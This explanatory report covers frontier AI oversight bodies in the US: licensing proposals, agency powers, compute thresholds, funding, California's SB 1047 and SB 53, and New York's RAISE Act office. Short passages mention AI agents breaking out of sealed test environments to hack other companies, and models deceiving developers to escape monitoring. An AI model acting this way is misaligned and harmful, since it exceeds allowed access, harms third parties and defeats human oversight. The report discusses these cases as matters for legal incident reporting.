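# Government bodies for frontier AI oversight: their powers, their funding and how their rules spread

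## What an AI oversight body is and what powers it can hold

An AI oversight body is a public agency, office or board whose legal task is to supervise the companies that build the most capable AI models. Lawmakers call these frontier models, and most US legal texts define them as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). An oversight body's powers can range from sending a legislature a yearly letter of advice to ordering that a model be switched off.

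California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such a framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. A state can pass a frontier AI law without creating a dedicated oversight body, as California did with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law divides the work among existing agencies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to definitions and the Attorney General sues violators. New York will have a dedicated body under its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The text from the New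 York State Senate (2026) creates an office to carry out the act inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Existing regulators also apply general laws to AI. A consumer protection agency that sues a chatbot company for false advertising is regulating AI, but under a statute that covers every advertiser, and usually after the harm has occurred. A public compute body, by contrast, supplies computing power for research and supervises nobody. SB 53 provides for one, a consortium meant to be housed within the University of California and widen access to computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA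 SB 53* (2025). New York's equivalent, the Empire AI consortium, could in principle train a very large model, and the RAISE Act exempts it.

### The licensing idea of 2023

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held an early public discussion of whether to oversee AI through a new agency or existing ones. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He would also require independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Senator Lindsey Graham had already compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence.

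Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and said that existing authorities could already regulate in their own domains. Senator Chris Coons replied that those authorities lacked resources and statutory powers. Montgomery's position is easier to defend where an existing regulator covers the harm, as with election advertising, than for the theft of a model from a developer's servers, which can happen before anyone has used the model.

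Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out a fuller design in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They called for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance. These mechanisms ranged from voluntary certification, through an authority with power to fine, to licensing. They reserved licences for the highest-risk activities and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. A licence could cover deployment, much as a drug needs approval before sale. It could also cover development, much as the United States requires special certification for experimental aircraft, because companies use models internally before release and thieves can steal them. They also warned that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, which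 is relevant because several of the contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

### Eight powers, from advice to emergency orders

A legislature can choose from a range of powers, here in rising order of strength.

1. Advice: the body recommends and someone else decides. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.
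2. Guidance: the body publishes standards that do not bind by themselves. The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, is an example.
3. Registration: developers must file information about themselves. New York will require this of large frontier developers, which under the RAISE Act are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, counting affiliates.
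4. Receiving incident reports: developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both shorten the limit to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.
5. Rulemaking: the body issues binding regulations. New York's office may use this power to add reporting and publication duties.
6. Approving auditors: the body decides who may assess developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have an Under Secretary license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that judge whether a developer controls its risks adequately, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).
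7. Licensing: developers need permission, which the body can refuse or withdraw. This was Altman's proposal.
8. Emergency orders: the body stops or restricts a model at once. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could do so in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk, for about 45 days provisionally and then for up to 90 days, renewably, by PolicyRisk's summary.

The FRONTIER Act is a bill and has no legal force. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

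The ranking is rough because an emergency order, the most drastic power on the list, is temporary, whereas a licensing system applies to every covered model all the time. Another body may also hold the power to punish. In New York, the Attorney General, not the new office, sues over a missing incident report or a misleading statement about risk.

### Registration and licence

New York requires large frontier developers to register, a duty that is easy to mistake for licensing. Under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the developer renews it every two years or when something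 material changes. The office then adds the developer to a public list. The section gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete and truthful statement because it thinks a model is dangerous.

The penalties also suit a filing duty. A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, plus any assessments it owes. Over a year, the fine comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold at which the rule applies.

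A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. Under the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues describe, the developer must demonstrate that it meets safety standards before it releases the model widely, and it keeps the licence only while it continues to meet them. A scheme's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a licensing scheme. The US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins requires most holders to "register", but they must also undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspections, which is much closer to licensing than anything in New York's statute. The FRONTIER Act uses the word "license", but for auditors rather than developers.

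### How guidance comes to bind

A regulation is legally binding because a statute authorizes the agency to issue it, usually after public notice and comment. Guidance is not binding in itself, but it can carry weight in court. If a model contributes to an injury and the victim sues for negligence, the court must decide whether the developer took the care that a sensible company in its position would have taken. Few judges or jurors know what careful development of a frontier model looks like, so the victim's lawyers have good reason to offer the agency's guidance as a description of it. A developer that ignored the guidance will have to explain why, although ignoring it does not by itself prove negligence and following it is not a complete defence. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue, but it leaves remedies under other law untouched, so negligence suits of this kind remain possible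 in New York.

Under New York's statute, the office may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead of the state rule. If it declares that choice and then fails to meet the document's standards, it violates state law.

Voluntary standards can also become binding through the frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, and must then comply with that framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that copies a voluntary standard into its framework therefore makes that standard enforceable against itself, which also gives it a reason to promise little. Neither California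 nor New York sets minimum standards. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 found that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. In New York, a further bill would require the office to issue regulations setting minimum standards by 1 July 2028. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) page shows the bill in committee.

### The compute threshold

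Before any of these powers matters, a model has to be large enough for the law to apply. The compute threshold is the number of training operations above which it does, and a standard approximation allows anyone to estimate where a model falls:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count in the formula.

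Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is above the line. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens is below it:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The smaller model would need nearly 42 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The larger one exceeds it by only a fifth, and its developer could stay below it by stopping at 16 trillion tokens, which would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations. California and New York both guard against this by counting later training as well as the original run. After the 16-trillion-token run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that used about 4 percent as much compute would bring the total to the threshold.

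A developer can work out whether a model will cross a compute threshold before training starts, but nobody knows for certain what the model can do until it exists. Altman told the senators that compute was the easiest test but perhaps not the best, and that the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. Anderljung and colleagues treated compute as a first filter, because better data and algorithms can substitute for it. Some strong models now fall below 10^26.

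So it matters who can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. An amended version of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required a new Frontier Model Division to update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The federal Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which Congress did not pass, also started from 10^26. It would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes at least every two years, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

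### Who pays, and what the money does to independence

An oversight body can get its money from appropriations, which the legislature votes from general revenue, or from fees on the companies it regulates. Appropriations keep the companies' money out of the budget, but a legislature that dislikes the body's work or loses interest in it can cut its funds without repealing any of the statute. The law that creates a body may also not fund it. The 2024 federal bill included a section authorizing appropriations, according to the table of contents on GovInfo, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still vote the money separately.

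New York chose to fund its office through fees. The department will charge large frontier developers pro rata shares of the full direct and indirect costs of administering the act. That should give the office steadier funding than yearly budget negotiations would, and a developer cannot lawfully withhold its share in protest. But the fees will fall on very few companies, so each has a large stake in the office's budget and good reason to dispute its growth. If one drops out, the others must cover its share.

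Fees do not guarantee independence from the legislature either. An early text of *SB 1047* would have let the Frontier Model Division charge fees, but put them in a fund that the division could spend "only upon appropriation by the Legislature". This would have shifted costs from taxpayers to developers, but legislators would still have controlled the division's use of the money.

Funding matters largely because it determines what staff a regulator can hire. A regulator that understands the technology less well than the companies do has to rely on what they tell it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that this makes capture more likely, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Their remedies include waiting periods before former regulators may work for regulated companies and rotating staff between roles, neither of which depends on where the budget comes from.

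### Five questions for any oversight body

An oversight body's strength is easier to judge from five questions than from its title. The first is who it covers, and whether that depends on compute, revenue or both. The second is what it can do on its own authority and what it must ask a court or legislature to do. The third is who appoints its head. New York's office reports to the Superintendent of Financial Services, whom the governor nominates and the state senate confirms, while the amended SB 1047 would have put its division under a separate board. The fourth is who pays for the body, and the fifth is who can overrule it. A court can strike down a regulation, and a legislature can rewrite the statute. Congress can also constrain a state body, since federal law can override state law.

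## California's Frontier Model Division: proposed in 2024, vetoed, then left out of the 2025 law

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have created a state board for frontier AI. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, and the law he signed in 2025 does not create a board. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

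The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down and assess its risks before release. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million in damage. The final version kept those duties but removed most of the public body that was to oversee them.

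### A division inside the Department of Technology

The 20 March 2024 version of the bill put a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's IT projects. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, the division would review developers' annual certifications of compliance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also issue guidance and standards, accredit outside parties to check developers against them, and publish anonymized reports of safety incidents. Developers could compare safety practices in a confidential forum hosted by the division without breaching antitrust law. By June, the bill also let the division charge fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work, as the Assembly privacy committee's *SB 1047* shows.

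Under the bill, the division could demand customer records from the operators of large computing clusters, but only the Attorney General could sue, and only a court could order a penalty or a shutdown. The division's main power was to issue guidance that some developers would have had to follow. If a developer could not establish before training that its model would lack hazardous capabilities, it had to "implement all covered guidance", which included the division's guidance, federal standards and industry best practice.

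### A board to supervise the division

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to require the division to update the compute threshold by regulation every year from 2027, because the committee expected a fixed definition of a covered model to go out of date. The amendments also made outside audits compulsory from 2028 and had the division accredit the auditors. According to the committee's analysis of 18 June, *SB 1047*, the division would then determine both who fell under the law and how strictly to enforce it.

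To keep that power in check, the committee proposed a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, with state senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. The governor could also appoint, and dismiss at will, an executive officer to run the board. The committee hoped that a mix of perspectives would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias". It also moved the division from the Department of Technology to its parent, the Government Operations Agency.

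The June text reserved a seat for the industry but contained no conflict-of-interest rule of its own for the person who filled it, which was odd for a guard against bias.

Under the same amendments, developers would also have to consider the division's guidance but no longer implement it. The division therefore lost a broad and rather informal power over developers' conduct, but gained the power to make binding rules on a narrow subject, the threshold, and to decide who could work as an auditor.

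The power over auditors lasted about two weeks. Under the June amendments, no developer could release a covered model from 2028 without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor. Requiring a certificate from a state-approved auditor was close to requiring a licence, though the committee was strictly right to insist that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime", since no agency would grant or refuse permission. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dropped both the certificate and the accreditation. Developers would still have to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the division would only publish guidance on how to conduct an audit. The text does not record who asked for the change.

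Under the July version, the division would also have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. It would have appointed an advisory committee to tell the governor when proclaiming an emergency might be necessary, but the governor would have kept the power to act.

### Discretion, expertise and moving thresholds

In June, opponents said little about the division itself. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the bill's requirements vague and impractical. The complaint about vagueness does bear on the division, because a vague duty leaves more to whoever interprets it. The Chamber of Commerce also complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, predicted that the bill would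 entrench the largest companies.

The sponsors replied that the bill applied to very few companies. Encode Justice pointed out that models above the threshold would cost at least $100 million and did not yet publicly exist. This addresses concerns about burdens on small firms better than concerns about the division's discretion, since the division could later change the threshold.

The bill originally let developers exempt a model from most duties by determining, before training, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model before it exists. The committee agreed and abolished the exemption, which was perhaps not what the Chamber wanted, because every covered model now faced the full set of duties. The division would therefore no longer receive these early certifications or publish benchmarks for them.

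The committee argued in *SB 1047* that the division's discretion was "considerably constrained". Any new threshold had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to pick out the models that posed the greatest risk. A regulator could defend many different thresholds under these criteria. The definition also required that the computing used to train the model cost more than $100 million, which was a firmer limit because the division could not change it.

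That cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. Lowering the compute threshold would not bring the cheaper model back under the law. The committee recognized this and said the legislature might have to change the cost test itself. The division therefore had less power to extend the law than its critics might have feared, but no similar limit stopped it from raising the compute threshold to exempt models.

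The committee's best evidence for adjustable thresholds concerned fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 percent of the 10^26 threshold, became responsible for the result as a new model. Below that level, the original developer stayed responsible. The committee compared this level with figures for GPT-4, an OpenAI model. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

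13 trillion ÷ 200,000 = 65 million

For a model of a given size, computing rises in proportion to the number of tokens. Behaviour could therefore start to change after fine-tuning that used about one 65-millionth of the original computing, and the original developer would be responsible for the model at every level of fine-tuning from there to 30 percent. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a dangerous capability, so the comparison does not establish the right threshold. It does show that legislators in 2024 had little basis for writing any particular number into a statute, which is a fair reason to let an agency revise it.

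The criticism about expertise was stronger. The June version of the bill reserved none of the board's five seats for someone with expertise in biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI safety, although the board would have to judge the division's work on those subjects. Wiener promised the committee that he would set out the board's structure and responsibilities in more detail, and he later did so.

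### The final text: a board without a division

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it the next day. The division had gone, and so had its fees and its fund. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in this final version, gives no reason for the removal. It kept the Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it to nine members:

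- The governor would appoint five, subject to senate confirmation: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an expert in AI safety, and an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
- The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members of its choice.

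Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in an entity that the board regulated. This would have made the industry seat harder to fill, since an employee with shares in a leading developer could not take it, though someone from a smaller AI company could. The board would have had weaker protection against political pressure. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could remove them at any time, so the governor could have replaced a majority of the board whenever he chose.

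The Government Operations Agency took over the rulemaking. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, it would have to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds and setting binding requirements for audits. It would also issue guidance on preventing critical harm. The regulations and guidance could not take effect until the board approved them, but the text gave the board no power to write rules of its own. If the agency missed the deadline for new thresholds, the original ones would stay in force.

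The final bill gave the agency power over audits, where the July version had offered only guidance. But it also brought the first compulsory audits forward to 1 January 2026, a year before the agency had to say how auditors should conduct them.

Most of the division's other work went to the Attorney General, who would receive developers' yearly statements of compliance, edited copies of their safety plans and audit reports, and notice of safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill no longer required anyone to publish anonymized incident reports or advise the governor on AI emergencies. It also provided no dedicated money for the board or the agency's new duties, which would have had to compete for funds in the ordinary state budget.

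By the end, California was proposing a panel of experts that could veto another agency's rules, instead of a regulator with its own staff and income.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his stated objections at length. They concern which models the bill covered and what evidence supported it, not the board.

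Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. The bill's text supports this objection. A model had to meet both a compute test and a cost test, and the agency could not change the cost test, so no regulation could have covered a cheap model built for designing pathogens, for example. But the law he signed a year later has the same gap. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

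His second objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions". This is partly right, because the duties applied to a model based on its size, regardless of how people used it. But they concerned only critical harm, so a developer had to assess its model once for the risk of catastrophe and did not face separate rules for each trivial task the model performed.

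Newsom also said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology and be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. Of his criticisms, this is the one the bill's text supports least. The bill required yearly updates to the thresholds, based on scientific literature, and it required the agency's audit rules and guidance to be consistent with those of the US AI Safety Institute, whose evidence-based work he praised in the same message. His criticism was stronger for the initial thresholds, as the committee's own doubts about fine-tuning show. The agency's power to make updates was also narrow, since it could change two compute numbers but could not replace compute with a test of what a model can do.

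Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, and he convened a working group to propose one. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent assessment. It also recommended that policymakers be able to change both what a threshold measures and its numerical value.

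### How SB 53 lost its regulator

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, never had a board. Under the July 2025 version, the Attorney General would instead receive incident reports and could redefine "large developer" by regulation each year from 2027. This power was in one way broader than the one in SB 1047, because the Attorney General could use measures other than compute, such as a model's capabilities or a company's resources. But if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to submit a proposal to the legislature instead of changing the definition by regulation.

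The privacy committee strengthened the bill in July. In its analysis, it compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and it added a requirement for yearly independent audits. Commenters on the working group's draft had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to let a market develop. It also doubted that the Attorney General was the right person to call in an emergency, so it amended the bill to require developers to alert law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatened lives.

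By September, legislators had removed much of this. They struck out the audits and the Attorney General's power to change definitions, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, instead of publishing their assessments as the earlier text had required. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it.

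The main oversight tasks changed hands as follows.

| Task | SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Changing whom or what the law covers | Division, by regulation | Government Operations Agency, with board approval | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
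| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None required |

### What the three agencies can do

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, shows that none of the three agencies has much discretion.

The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, runs the reporting system. It must review the critical safety incidents that developers report and may review reports from the public. Each large frontier developer also sends it a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state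 agencies. Its only rulemaking power is to designate a federal reporting standard that developers may follow in place of the state's. The act gives it no express power to demand more information or to order a developer to change anything.

The office may also learn of some dangers late. In the July version, any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counted as a critical safety incident. Under the enacted definition, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to tell the office until someone was hurt. Developers must report some deception before anyone is harmed, but only if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, does so outside a test, and demonstrably raises catastrophic risk as a result.

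The Department of Technology, where the division was originally to be housed, now has an advisory role. In its yearly review, it must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and under which a developer can know before training whether the law will apply. It may recommend a different kind of test, as the working group wanted, but any change requires a new act of the legislature. This arrangement is slower than the one Newsom vetoed, although he had demanded that regulation keep pace with the technology. Its advantage is that elected legislators decide how far the law reaches.

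The Attorney General enforces the act through civil suits and can seek up to $1 million per violation for a missed report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow the developer's own framework, even if no harm results. SB 1047's main penalties were larger but applied only where a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum started at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or about $10 million for a model just over that bill's cost threshold.

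SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. A company that trains a frontier model but has $500 million or less in revenue must still report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the act provides no civil penalty if it violates these requirements.

Dividing the work this way let California begin oversight without building a new agency. It also means that no state body is responsible for judging whether a developer's framework is good enough. The division proposed in SB 1047 could at least have addressed that question through its guidance.

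Under the act, the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must summarize incidents each year, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out how many incidents developers have reported. Enforcement should be easier to see, because the Attorney General must go to court to recover a penalty.

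## New York's oversight office in the Department of Financial Services

California's legislators removed a planned regulator from their bill, whereas New York added one to the RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and that version relied on existing agencies. Developers would have reported safety incidents to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, and the Attorney General alone would have enforced the act.

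Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York governors often approve a bill once its sponsors agree to pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, that rewrites parts of the first. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's two main sponsors, introduced the amendment on 8 January 2026. It repealed and replaced the entire earlier text, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

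The amendment that created the office also weakened the act. The 2025 version had allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to a law firm alert on Mondaq, and the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. It also removed a ban on large developers deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The repealed text still circulates, and readers can easily mistake it for the law. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), a page in a legal database, shows section 1422 of the General Business Law as setting penalties of up to $10 million. In the final act, section 1422 covers reporting (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*), and the penalties are in section 1427.

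### What a developer has to do

The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. It would apply to a company that earned more than $500 million last year, has trained a frontier model and wants to sell access to it in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters.

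The company must first file its disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company has to name only holders of 50 percent or more, and most such companies have none. The company must file again if the model changes owners.

The act requires registration rather than a licence, since it gives the office no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement or to remove a developer from its list. The office can presumably send back an incomplete statement. A company that failed to register would face daily fines rather than an order from the office to shut down. The Attorney General might go further, since New York's Executive Law lets her ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, but nobody has tried this against an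 AI developer that failed to register.

The company must then publish its frontier AI framework, which has to explain in detail, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

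The office does not approve the framework. The act does not require the company to send the office a copy, so by default the office's staff will read the same edited version that the company publishes on its website for the public.

The company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer's report must cover basic matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means, in short, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

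### Incidents and internal use

A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. If engineers learn at 9 a.m. on a Monday that their model has escaped control and injured someone, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the incident also puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. That authority can be the police, so the office may not be the first to hear. The short report includes the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model.

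New York took its definition of an incident from California. The definition matters more than the deadline because it leaves out most events in which nobody is hurt. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several recent cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. A case like this that hurt nobody and fell short of a catastrophe would count as an incident only if it met the definition's narrow test for deception. The 2025 text covered autonomous behaviour and control failures that merely increased the risk of critical harm, so it would probably have included more of these cases.

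Summaries of risk from internal use could fill part of this gap. Companies often use their most capable models internally before selling them, and a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk this creates. Summaries are due every three months by default, as in California, but in New York the office must agree to any other schedule. The office must restrict access to the summaries to authorized staff. The developer writes the summaries itself, and the act gives the office no express power to ask for the assessments behind them.

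The office must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to other government bodies, and must consider passing them to the Attorney General. Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. From 2028 the office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report containing anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, along with any changes it recommends to the act. Because only a handful of companies are large enough to register, the office may find it hard to publish anything specific about an incident without revealing whose model was involved.

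### What the office can add by regulation

The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office adopt the rules it needs to implement the act. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as information about what happened after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the submission of frameworks to the office.

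This is more than any of California's three agencies received. The office could require developers to file their frameworks with it, or to explain, a few weeks after an incident, what they had changed. It might also require notice of near misses, such as a theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone. A developer would object that the legislature had deliberately left such events out of the definition. The office could answer that the clause allows additional reporting and that its list of examples is not exhaustive. The wording favours the office, but I think the clause is too untested to conclude that the office has the better argument.

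The office has a much weaker legal basis for controlling what developers do than for controlling what they disclose. It cannot change the compute or revenue thresholds, because the statute sets them. The clause does not mention safety standards, compulsory audits or limits on release. Spangler reports that Hochul said in September 2026 the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. A rule requiring one would be hard to defend as a reporting requirement, so she would probably need another act.

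For incident reporting only, the office can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers may follow instead of New York's own rule. A developer that does so must send the office a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities, so it does not have to prepare two different reports. If the federal standard later falls below New York's, the office must withdraw the designation. The framework, the disclosure statement and the summaries of internal use remain under state rules.

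### Two enforcers

The office and the Attorney General enforce different parts of the act, with very different penalties.

| | The office | The Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Missing disclosure statement, false information in it, unpaid assessment | Missing or non-compliant document, false or misleading statement, unreported incident, failure to follow the developer's own framework |
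| Procedure | Notice and a hearing | Civil suit |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected statement, plus an amount equal to the assessments owed | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The Attorney General's penalties, set out in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), apply only to large frontier developers. They depend on the severity of the violation, and much may turn on how a court counts violations, which the act does not explain. If a developer sent no summaries of internal use for a year and the court treated each of the four as a separate violation, the maximum would be:

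$1 million + (3 × $3 million) = $10 million

If the court treated the whole year's silence as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million.

The two sets of penalties may also overlap. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that the developer must "transmit" under the act. If so, the Attorney General could seek $1 million from a company that never filed one, on top of the office's fine of $1,000 a day. The office's own penalty clause is more loosely drafted. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The penalty includes an amount equal to unpaid assessments, but it is unclear whether paying that amount settles the debt or is owed in addition to it.

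### Dividing the cost

Large frontier developers pay for the office "in pro rata shares", meaning in proportion, so the calculation has this form:

developer's share = total cost × (developer's measure ÷ sum of that measure for all large frontier developers)

The act does not specify the measure. It could be revenue, computing power or the number of frontier models, or each developer could have an equal share.

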